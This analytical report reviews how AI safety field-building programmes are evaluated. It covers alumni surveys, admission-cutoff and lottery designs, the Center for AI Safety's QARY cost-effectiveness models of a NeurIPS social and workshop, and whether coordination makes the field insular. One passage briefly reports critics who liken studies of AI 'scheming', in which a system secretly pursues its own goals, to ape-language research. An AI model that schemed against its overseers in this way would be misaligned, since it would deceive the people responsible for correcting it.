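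Respondents also have to remember events from years earlier. Those in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, on average. A striking event is easier to recall than months of reading or a friend's gradual influence. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research told Bergal that he probably owed his job to a conversation with a Redwood researcher in a hot tub at a student retreat. He may be right, but he had also joined a Harvard reading group, made most of his close friends there and gone through MATS.

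When people pass through several programmes, each programme can count the same success. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credited a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, his mentor and the donors who provided Apollo's initial funding. Arb lists Apollo among the projects that AI Safety Camp participants started with people they met there. These may all have been necessary, in which case each can truthfully claim that Apollo depended on it. But a funder who adds up the claims will count Apollo several times and overestimate what the next grant to any of them would achieve.

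Even an accurate account of one person's career doesn't show who else the employer could have hired. Thomas-Walters notes that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have joined it and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Suppose 40% of a programme's successful alumni would not have joined the field without it, and each employer could have hired someone 80% as good. If the runners-up would find equally useful work elsewhere in the field, the programme has added 40% of a researcher per placement. If they would leave the field instead, it has added only 8% (0.4 × 0.2). None of the programmes she examined had published anything on this. To find out, a programme would only need to ask the hiring manager what the organisation would have done if the candidate had not applied.

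Some new jobs may also do harm. In the comments on Bergal's article, readers worried that field-building also supplies people who make AI more capable. MATS replied that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on capabilities, and argued that this is far better than the break-even ratio. Arb assumed that more safety research is good. Someone who thinks work at a frontier AI company does more harm than good would judge the same careers very differently.

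Surveys are more reliable when they ask people what they need. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* discusses one such survey, which AI Safety Support ran in 2021. Linda Linsefors, who had helped run it, estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so they were hardly typical of the field. But she recalled that a substantial fraction wanted help that already existed. The organisers could conclude, without a comparison group, that their directories were failing to reach people.

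### Comparing people near the admission line

Many programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If scores near the cut-off depend mostly on luck, the two groups should be alike except for the programme. The full version of this method, a regression discontinuity design, tests for a sudden jump in later success at the cut-off score, which the gradual difference between weaker and stronger applicants cannot explain.

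An evaluator would first have to define success. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Evaluators can usually find both on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so rejected applicants would not have to fill in a survey. The organisers would still need consent or another legal basis to use applicants' data for this, because people submitted it to apply for a place.

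Some evidence suggests that scores near the cutoff mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The average change was close to zero, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had originally been rated below average. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* reports that application scores for a student fellowship on effective altruism did not predict how engaged people later became. A commenter there pointed out that the organisers could follow only the people they admitted. If they rejected nearly everyone with a low score, scores might predict engagement quite well among all applicants and still appear useless among those admitted.

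The main obstacle is small sample size. Suppose 30% of applicants just below the admission cutoff have safety jobs after 18 months, and the programme would raise this to 45%. By the standard formula, an evaluator would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, many of them presumably well above the cutoff, and most programmes are much smaller. Several organisers would therefore have to pool their data, which would show whether such programmes work in general but not which one works best.

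The strongest participants may also get most of a programme's benefits. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, wrote that it runs mostly for the best three people in a group of about 15, and that comparing applicants near the admission cutoff would miss them. When another reader raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, and her design cannot show which matters more. A funder can use it to decide whether to pay for ten extra places, but it is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

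*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that rejection can drive motivated people out of the field, and that many organisations send all rejected applicants the same letter, however close they came to getting in. If those who narrowly missed out give up because of the letter, comparing their careers with participants' careers will make the programme look better than it is. Telling them how close they came would be kinder and make the comparison fairer.

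### Drawing lots

Random allocation would remove most doubts about whether the groups were alike. A programme with 100 places could admit its 80 strongest applicants as usual and fill the last 20 places by lottery from the next 40. The 20 who lost the lottery would form the comparison group. Eight such rounds, or one round at each of eight programmes, would provide the 160 people needed in each group.

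Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to randomising admissions when a reader of the audit suggested it. MATS does not pay its mentors, who choose their own fellows and want the best people available. He also thought time was too short to admit weaker fellows or wait 6 to 18 months for results. The mentor objection is serious for MATS because a mentor might leave if someone else picked their fellows. Randomising only among applicants a mentor considers equally good would avoid most of this problem, but it would take longer to reach a useful sample size.

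A workshop could use a lottery more easily, because no host has to supervise the guests for three months. FAR.AI could reserve 40 of its 200 places for a draw among suitable applicants, then ask everyone in the draw six months later whom they had worked with. Organisers could also assign some one-to-one meetings at random. The Harvard experiment randomised sessions similarly, but it measured joint grant applications, which were so rare that a workshop for 200 people would need to measure something more common, such as whether a pair had exchanged drafts.

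### Joint papers before and after

An evaluator could use publication records to study a workshop's effects without changing admissions. They could list everyone who attended and count the pairs from different institutions who wrote papers together in the two years before the workshop and the two years after. The study would need a comparison group, because the number of safety papers has grown so fast that most researchers will have more co-authors than they did two years ago.

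Suppose guests formed 10 such pairs before the workshop and 25 afterwards, while an equal number of similar researchers who did not attend formed 8 and then 16. The guests' total rose by 15 and the others' by 8, so the evaluator would credit the workshop with about 7 pairs. People invited to a later workshop would make a good comparison group, since they had passed the same selection but had not yet attended.

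This approach suits coordinating bodies better than career tracking does, because it measures links directly. It would miss advice that stopped someone from pursuing a bad idea, and it would undercount company staff who cannot publish. It is also slow, because papers take time to write. But an organiser with several years of guest lists could start immediately, without relying on anyone's memory.

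### Who has used these designs

Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and Constellation's Astra Fellowship. None had published a comparison group, followed up its rejected applicants or allocated places at random. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had decided in advance which outcomes to measure, so each could later report the most flattering ones. She used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the original page. She specialises in evaluation, was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

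Her audit did not specifically cover workshops or shared offices, but their organisers do not seem to have published such studies either. The closest example she found comes from effective altruism. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of regional conferences and a comparison group, and looked at how each changed over time. The researchers could have used the conferences' admissions process to find applicants who were narrowly rejected, but they did not.

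The audit soon prompted ML4Good to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned one for its next intake.

Kidd thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, whereas better-funded organisations had little reason to do so. This is probably true, so funders could change the situation. Kidd also disclosed that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. These investigations may well be better than anything public, but other funders cannot learn from them and applicants cannot challenge them.

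Coefficient says it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how its grantees monitor their results. Kairos is building a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, which could make it much easier to follow people across programmes. Coefficient could sensibly start by asking its largest grantees to add a consent box to their application forms and keep the scores of everyone they reject. This would cost almost nothing, and nobody will be able to do the study later without those records.

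## Cost-effectiveness models of events and programmes

Surveys and career records can give a funder a rough idea of what one programme achieved. To decide whether to spend its next $100,000 on a workshop, a prize or a researcher's salary, the funder also needs their very different results expressed in one unit. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety commissioned models intended to do this, some for student programmes and some for programmes aimed at working researchers. The second set, which appears in its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), includes two events of the kind that coordinating bodies run.

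The models reflect what the Center's staff and some programme organisers believed in mid-2023 about which topics mattered and how neglected they were. Nobody seems to have published an update or a similarly detailed model of AI safety events since. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, developed a much more general tool that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk by its effect on total welfare. To assess a workshop with it, a user would first have to estimate how much the workshop reduced the risk of a catastrophe, which is harder than estimating how many people changed their research.

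### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work that meets four conditions:

- it consists of 2,000 hours of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks)
- a research scientist does it
- that scientist has average ability for the machine-learning research community
- the topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the attempt to make models resist inputs designed to fool them.

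The modellers weighted research time by who did the work and how relevant it was to safety. They valued an hour of a professor's time at 10 hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time at a tenth of a scientist's hour. They gave research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) a relevance of 10, research on keeping models from seeking power 100, and topics with little bearing on safety 0. They also made deductions for years before a researcher's peak and for the chance that the person leaves AI, and discounted for delay at 20% a year.

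For one participant, the calculation over a 60-year period is

QARYs = *S* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

where *S* is the weight for the type of researcher, *A* is ability, *h* is the share of a full research year worked, *r* is the relevance of the topic, *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak, *d* is the time discount and *q* is the chance of still working in AI. The modellers did this twice, with and without the programme, and multiplied the difference by the number of participants. Dividing by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

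The Center for AI Safety illustrates its cost-effectiveness model with a hypothetical programme that spends $100,000 on 100 scientists. Each scientist would otherwise work on irrelevant topics for 60 years, and the programme gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. With no discounting, the programme produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per scientist, which is 60 QARYs in total, or 600 per $1 million.

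### A party worth 150 research years

The NeurIPS ML Safety Social was an informal gathering at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. About half of its $5,200 budget went on fixed costs such as preparation. The modellers tried to count everyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who ran the published code got an average of about 310 attendees, equivalent to 680 scientists because the model weights professors heavily.

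The reader also found the assumed change in their later work. The average relevance of an attendee's research rises from 0.206 to 0.2574, an increase of 0.0514. Over 60 undiscounted years this would yield 680 × 0.0514 × 60, or about 2,100 QARYs. The deductions for delay, productivity and people leaving AI reduce that by a factor of 14, so the 60 years count as only about 4.3. The result is therefore

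680 × 0.0514 × 4.3 ≈ 150 QARYs

150 / 0.0052 ≈ 29,000 QARYs per $1 million

The increase of 0.0514 is modest in one sense. The code derives it by dividing a total gain of 20.6 among 400 attendees. Almost the same total would result from two people moving to trojans research, or from a one-in-five chance that a single person moves from an irrelevant topic to one with a relevance of 100 and stays there.

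If the benefit takes the form of one rare conversion, following up the attendees of one social could not confirm the guess. Even if the guess were right, about four socials in five would produce no conversion. The organisers would have to run about 14 socials without a conversion before they had good reason to doubt it.

The reader also pointed out that the code divides by 400 attendees but then assumes an average of about 312. Using the same number in both places would raise the benefit by 28%, to about 190 QARYs. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the 20.6 figure.

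### The alternatives

The table sets the social beside the other programmes that the Center for AI Safety compared, including some hypothetical ones.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for research on power-seeking (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
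| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for a year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Nearly all the workshop's budget went on awards for papers, and only about $520 went on the event itself. Compared with running the same workshop with $75,000 less in awards, the extra spending adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. On these figures, the organisers could have done much better by cutting the awards and spending the money on something else.

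The result for a prize depends heavily on its topic. The hypothetical prize differs from the Trojan Detection Challenge only in having $15,000 less to award and a topic with a relevance of 100 instead of 10, yet its result is 9,900 instead of 390. The Center's staff set those relevance scores, and another organisation with different priorities could reverse them.

In the direct-funding cases, the money moves someone from an irrelevant topic to trojans research. The modellers assumed this person has 10 times the average ability, so a scientist produces 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs in a year, or 84 after small deductions for delay and productivity. A PhD student counts for a tenth as much per hour, works at only about half their peak productivity, and does much of the work in later years.

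In the model, a social is 170 times as cost-effective as funding an exceptionally able full-time scientist because the social costs about $15 per person. The comparison also favours the social because most of its assumed benefit seems to come from topics with a relevance of 100, whereas the scientist works on one with a relevance of 10. If a donor paid the same scientist to work on a topic with a relevance of 100, the result would be about 1,700 per $1 million, and the social would be 17 times as cost-effective.

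### How much the result depends on one guess

Sensitivity analysis means varying one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The social's benefit is proportional to the assumed change in attendees' later work, so this input is easy to test.

| Average rise in relevance | Share of the original guess | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | About equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0514 | All | 150 | 29,000 | |
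| 0.0257 | Half | 75 | 14,400 | |
| 0.0058 | 1/9 | 17 | 3,300 | The workshop |
| 0.0007 | 1/74 | 2 | 390 | The Trojan Detection Challenge |
| 0.0003 | 1/170 | 0.9 | 170 | Funding a scientist |
| 0.00006 | 1/820 | 0.2 | 35 | Funding a PhD student |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | |

The social is as cost-effective as directly funding a scientist when the average rise in relevance is only 0.0003. That corresponds to about a 1 in 80 chance that one of 400 attendees permanently takes up trojans research. It is hard to be confident that a good party does less than this. The social therefore remains more cost-effective than direct funding even if the guess about the rise in relevance is very wrong, as long as the true effect is positive.

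The social's lead over the workshop is much less secure. The two would tie if the modellers had underestimated, by a factor of about nine, how much the workshop changed participants' later work relative to the social. An error that large is quite plausible, because some workshop participants had written a paper for it and the others had sat through at least one complete talk, while a person could count as attending the social after six minutes.

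The estimate also depends on how long the change lasts. The modellers assumed it would last for the rest of a career. If it lasted only a year, the social would produce about 30 QARYs, or 5,800 per $1 million. If everyone went back to their old topics after a month, the social would produce around 500 QARYs per $1 million.

Raising the discount rate from 20% a year to 30%, which the modellers also considered plausible, would lower the social's figure to about 18,000. It would not change the ranking of the events, since they all affect research that starts immediately. Some people would prefer a negative discount rate because they expect the best safety research to need more advanced models. The modellers discounted later work because they thought early work does more to shape a small field. By that reasoning, at 20% a year, a social in 2026 is worth about half as much as the same social in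 2023.

The Center for AI Safety ran its own tests and found the social's result less stable than the workshop's. In one test, staff spend 1.8 times as many hours on the event and earn 1.3 times as much. If the social's $2,700 of fixed costs is all staff time, those costs rise to about $6,400, which is more than the budget, leaving no money for guests in the model. In practice, the organisers would probably have found the extra money. If the social had cost around $9,000 for the same turnout, it would still have produced nearly 17,000 QARYs per $1 million.

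### Measured and guessed inputs

| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Cost | The budget, with an allowance for uncertain staff hours |
| Attendance | A very rough estimate of how many people stayed over five minutes |
| Weight for each type of researcher | The modellers' judgement |
| Ability | Average for everyone at these events, by assumption |
| Relevance of each topic | The Center's judgement |
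| Change in attendees' later work | Organisers' beliefs, adjusted for consistency |
| Discount for delay | The Center's judgement |

In these models, only the cost is close to a measured figure. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that most of its assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought". It recommends improving the most important one by comparing participants' publications before and after an event with those of a control group. Evaluators could use the same guest lists for this comparison and for a count of new joint papers.

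Budget and attendance are also the inputs an organiser can most easily improve. An organiser who relied on the model would have good reason to fill the room as cheaply as possible, even if a smaller, more expensive event would change more people's research.

### Readers' objections

Several readers asked where the numbers came from. The reader who ran the code was surprised by the model's results for a social event, which were a 25% rise in the relevance of people's research and half a QARY per attendee. The modellers replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programmes what participants would work on with and without the programmes, then combined the answers with the Center's relevance scores.

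The example was the workshop, which received papers from about 107 separate groups of authors. The organisers expected it to lead to 0.05 papers on topics with a relevance of 100 and 0.25 on topics with a relevance of 10, none of which would otherwise have existed. They also expected six papers on less relevant topics, each with a 30% chance of being due to the workshop. Together these add 9.45 to the total relevance of the papers, or about 0.09 per paper received. More than half of the 9.45 comes from a 5% chance of one paper on a topic with a relevance of 100.

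The same reply appears to contain an error. It assigns a relevance of 100 to 3% of the papers that would exist anyway, 10 to another 30% and 1 to a further 30%. These three groups alone bring the average to 6.3, but the reply gives 3.41. One of the percentages may be wrong, but the discrepancy shows how hard it is for an outsider to check the inputs.

The reader still objected that turning organisers' intuitions into decisions might help the Center, but other people would learn little from it beyond what those intuitions were. The modellers agreed that the process was far from perfect and said they would rather survey participants before and after. But they argued that the ranking did not depend much on these guesses, because the assumed effects on people's research differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, compared with about 20 for the cost per participant and seven for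 the average weight of a participant.

This defence works only if the effects are as similar as the guesses. As the reader pointed out, changing both programmes' effects by the same amount cannot change their order. The comparison depends on whether a workshop changes people's research far more than a social does, and the similarity of the two guesses is not evidence that it doesn't.

The weights for ability and type of researcher also puzzled readers. One could not see how a year's funding for one scientist could produce 84 years of research, and another explained that the figure combined 10 times the ability with 10 times the relevance. A third searched the code for the ability of 10 and found every ability setting at 1. The modellers defended valuing a scientist at 10 new PhD graduates by arguing that scientists' jobs are hard to get and that the average scientist probably has more than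 10 times as many citations. But scientists have had longer to collect citations, so the citation ratio probably overstates how much more an hour of their work is worth.

The social's estimate depends more on the weight of 10 given to professors. If professors counted the same as scientists, the 310 attendees would equal at most 310 scientists instead of 680. The social would then produce at most about 68 QARYs, or 13,000 per $1 million, which would still rank first in the table.

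### AI Safety Camp on the same scale

Holton tried converting the results of his AI Safety Camp assessment into QARYs. He used a cost of $30,000 per new researcher, the top of Arb's range, and assumed that each would do 10 quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of safety research, which comes to about 333 QARYs per $1 million. This is close to the 340 estimated for undergraduate research stipends in the Center's student models.

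One of the modellers replied that 10 discounted years was much too high. With a 20% annual discount, even a researcher who worked for ever would contribute only five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5). The figure would be lower still because some of the camp's alumni would become engineers, who count for a tenth as much as scientists in the model.

Holton then reduced the 10 years to 4.5, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the engineers. This gave 333 × 0.45 / 2, or about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve the figure again. The revised estimate is between those for a university student group (140) and the Center's summer course for undergraduates (19).

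The figures of 333 and 75 do not show that the camp is worse value than a NeurIPS social, because Holton implicitly gave the camp's researchers a relevance of 1. Giving them a relevance of 10, as for work on trojans, would raise the 75 to 750, and a relevance of 100 would raise it to 7,500. The camp's estimate also starts from a record of what particular people did afterwards, unlike the social's.

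### Effects outside the calculation

The modellers assessed each programme separately and acknowledged leaving out interactions between programmes. The social and the workshop both took place at NeurIPS, so some people may have attended both. Adding the two estimates, 150 and 360 QARYs, could then count one person's change of topic twice.

Programmes can also compete for the same mentors. A commenter on *AI safety field-building projects I'd like to see* reported asking a MATS organiser about setting up a rival programme at MIT. The organiser reportedly thought only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people could do that kind of mentoring. That number is out of date, since MATS alone planned for 100 mentors in summer 2026, but a new fellowship may still take mentors from an existing one. If it does, a model that credits the new fellowship with all its fellows' research will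 overstate what it adds.

A donor with $1 million could not buy 29,000 QARYs by funding socials. At $5,200 each, the money would pay for 192 socials with about 60,000 attendees in total. There are not that many large machine-learning conferences, and the same researchers would keep turning up. The Center for AI Safety makes a similar point, and expects a funder with a large budget to do best by supporting several kinds of programme. The estimate for the social is a reason to hold one at any suitable conference that lacks one, but it gives little guidance on how to spend the rest of the money.

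The published relevance scores go no lower than 0, so leaving an irrelevant topic can never count as harmful. Someone who met an AI company's recruiter at the social and went on to make AI models more dangerous would count the same as someone who worked on an unrelated problem. If such work had a relevance of −100, a 20% chance that one attendee would take it up would cancel the social's entire benefit.

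Selective programmes can also harm the people they reject. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* thought rejection was hardest on applicants who were already unsure of themselves. The commenter recalled that the camp had accepted about 80% of applicants in 2018, whereas MATS accepted around 3% in 2023. Open socials avoid this harm because they turn nobody away, unlike invitation-only workshops.

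Growth may lower the quality of a field. *AI safety undervalues founders* cites an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement for this reason, and counters that the frontier AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about it. The companies' example is not very reassuring, because a research field, unlike a company, cannot dismiss people who turn out to be unsuitable. The models do not include any loss of quality in existing researchers' work when new researchers join.

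The models count the benefit of the social moving people to more relevant topics, but not the benefit of helping people who already work on those topics to work faster. For a coordinating body, this is the most important omission, and it probably leads the models to underestimate the value of events. Suppose two scientists of average ability, both studying trojans, meet at the social, and one learns enough to avoid three months of work that the other has already done. That saves a quarter of a year at a relevance of 10, or 2.5 QARYs. This is nearly three times the benefit the social needs to match direct funding of a scientist, even if nobody changes topic.

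## Whether coordination keeps the field closed

An introduction can save a researcher three months, but if the same few organisers make most of the introductions, people in different institutions may end up with the same assumptions, funders and friends. Critics accuse the field of being closed to outsiders, dependent on a handful of donors and too close to the companies it studies. Coordinating bodies did not create these problems, but they can ease or worsen them when they choose guests, fellows and office members.

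### A community that checks its own work

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how AI safety researchers form and spread their ideas. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they collaborated, they analysed four activities: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

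Some argue that community-building activities reinforce each other. A student might read about AI risk in a university club, find the forums, take a job at a company that builds language models, and keep reading papers on the forums in the evenings. Each step is sensible, but nearly everyone the student hears from has the same concerns. A prize can have a similar effect, because a competition for research on power-seeking mostly attracts people who already accept that power-seeking is the problem.

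This is a convincing account of how a belief could spread without much testing. It can't show that AI safety is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues examined only this community in depth, and not others such as AI ethics. Most academic fields also recruit through their own courses and referee their own papers.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that friends who live and work in the same few buildings can mistake groupthink for truth. It cites a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. The researchers observed that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They took the risk seriously and wanted stricter evidence. The engineer Eric Drexler complains more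 broadly that the field assumes any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal struggling to survive, although AI systems have no such evolutionary history.

A simple identity, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem, explains why shared assumptions matter even when everyone is competent:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of members from the group's average

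A shared office that makes people agree without making them more accurate makes the group's judgement worse. If a capability will arrive in 10 years and two forecasters both say 14, each is wrong by four years, and so is their average. If one says 14 and the other says 6, each is still wrong by four years, but their average is right. But bringing in people who know much less raises the average error of the group's members, which can cancel the benefit of the newcomers' different views.

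Defenders of a close community usually say it saves time on vetting strangers and waiting for conferences. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. Peer review in computer science also works poorly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML has condemned the practice.

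Mainstream venues are not neutral either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. If so, safety researchers who moved to the big conferences would replace their current blind spots with different ones.

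Members of the community also disagree with one another more than critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 experts and concludes that the field is more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. However, the interviewer asked the experts to give their own views rather than defer to others, so the answers may understate how much people defer when choosing projects.

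These replies justify sharing early results among people who trust each other, but they are a weaker reason for sharing them with no one else. David Krueger found that safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason may be true, but colleagues who already agree are the least likely to notice a mistake they share.

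### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased hiring software and unaccountable automated decisions. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would include most AI ethics, but they find that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if their field were narrower.

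Some ethics researchers think attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how far this disagreement keeps the two groups apart.

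They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 by filtering with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checking the results with a language model. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that concerned safety, then combined the scores of each author's papers. To map collaboration, they linked authors who had written together and excluded anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

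Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1% for the whole author network. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. These three figures fit together if, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross the divide:

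- all links: (47 + 36) / 100 = 83%
- links involving safety authors: 47 / (47 + 17) = 73%
- links involving ethics authors: 36 / (36 + 17) = 68%.

With two groups of equal size and partners picked at random, homophily would be about 50%. To test whether the real figure could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times while keeping the links fixed. In a second test, they randomised whom each author was linked to while keeping each author's number of links the same. The observed homophily was well above what either method produced.

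However, part of the 83.1% comes from the labelling method. Co-authors all receive their joint paper's score, so they tend to get similar labels whatever their reasons for working together. Someone who has written only safety papers can never have a link to someone who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count for both. The 17 cross-links must therefore involve some of the 2,328 authors (51% of the total) whose papers mix the two vocabularies and whom the calculation apparently assigned to one side. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between authors and their papers. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers written without the collaborator in question.

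The claim that a few brokers hold AI safety and ethics together also needs care. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging links, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. Well-connected people lie on most paths in almost any co-authorship network, so little of this concentration is specific to safety and ethics.

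| Best-connected authors removed | Homophily | Cross-group paths through the top 5% | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% |

Removing the 200 best-connected authors, 4.4% of the network, raises homophily to 89.7%, so the share of links that cross the divide falls from about 17% to 10%. These authors evidently account for a disproportionate share of the links across the divide. An organiser who wanted to protect those links could introduce the authors' younger co-authors to each other, so that the links do not all depend on the same senior people.

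These findings measure separation between safety and ethics research, not between institutions. A paper by one safety researcher at Google DeepMind and another at Oxford counts as insular, and a paper on fairness and jailbreaks from a single university department can count as a bridge. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research first appears. Coordinating bodies may have connected companies, universities and charities well while doing little to connect safety with ethics.

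Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, fill part of that gap by including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored 3,536 papers on how seriously they discussed the other field and how far they combined its ideas with their own. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and 59, or 1.7%, as bridging the two. The researchers checked 272 papers and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the improvement is not independent evidence that the model scored accurately.

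The 95.4% figure is also weaker evidence of hostility than it seems, since someone proving a theorem about a training method has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. It is more troubling that none of the 59 bridging papers, which mostly discuss values and seldom involve building anything, dealt with robustness to attacks, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

### A few funders and many friends

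A funder can influence a field without telling anyone what to conclude. If it pays for the fellowships, the office space and the grants that follow, a young researcher will notice which topics lead to a salary and a place to work. Mentors also pass on their interests to fellows, some of whom become mentors themselves.

Mechanistic interpretability is the most disputed example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided. According to Transformer, he attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, described the field's attraction in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area.

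Hendrycks has his own research priorities, and the surge had other possible causes. The work can be done on small models, produces striking pictures and appeals to people who like taking things apart. To show that funders caused the surge, someone would have to check whether applicants who received grants went on to choose different topics from similar applicants who did not. Still, the concern does not depend on one topic. When one evaluator can assess the same programme for two grantmakers, as happened to AI Safety Camp, an unpopular approach has fewer chances of funding than the number of funders suggests.

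Personal ties add to this dependence. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, came from frontier companies. METR has also hired people from Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Transformer reports that Christiano later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. These ties link a tester, some of the companies it tests, a government institute and a major donor.

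All of this has innocent explanations. The field was tiny for years, and effective altruists were among the few donors willing to fund it. Most people Transformer interviewed thought their colleagues generally handled conflicts in good faith. But outsiders can't easily check this, and a rejected applicant may reasonably wonder whether a stranger would have made the same decision. New donations from AI company staff could give applicants more funders to approach, but they will spread influence less if the new donors hire the same advisers. They will also bring the field closer to the companies.

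### Recruits and credibility for the companies

Gabriel Wu's career shows how field-building can lead a researcher to a job at an AI company. According to Bergal's 2026 case for capacity-building, he joined a weekly discussion of existential risk at Harvard, attended a long workshop in California, and took a training course that introduced him to people at Constellation. He then interned at Redwood Research, directed Harvard's student safety group, and worked with the Alignment Research Center before several people persuaded him to join OpenAI's alignment team. Donors paid for much of this kind of training and networking, and OpenAI hired a researcher whom several other organisations had already tested.

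Whether that is a success depends on what such researchers do once they arrive. One reader of Bergal's article argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that field-building, counting those companies, had probably done more harm than good so far. Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it for the public concern about catastrophic risks and for the people who have spent years on the problem. Bergal agreed, and added that AI now attracts so much money and talent for other reasons that field-building is unlikely to speed it up as much as it once might have.

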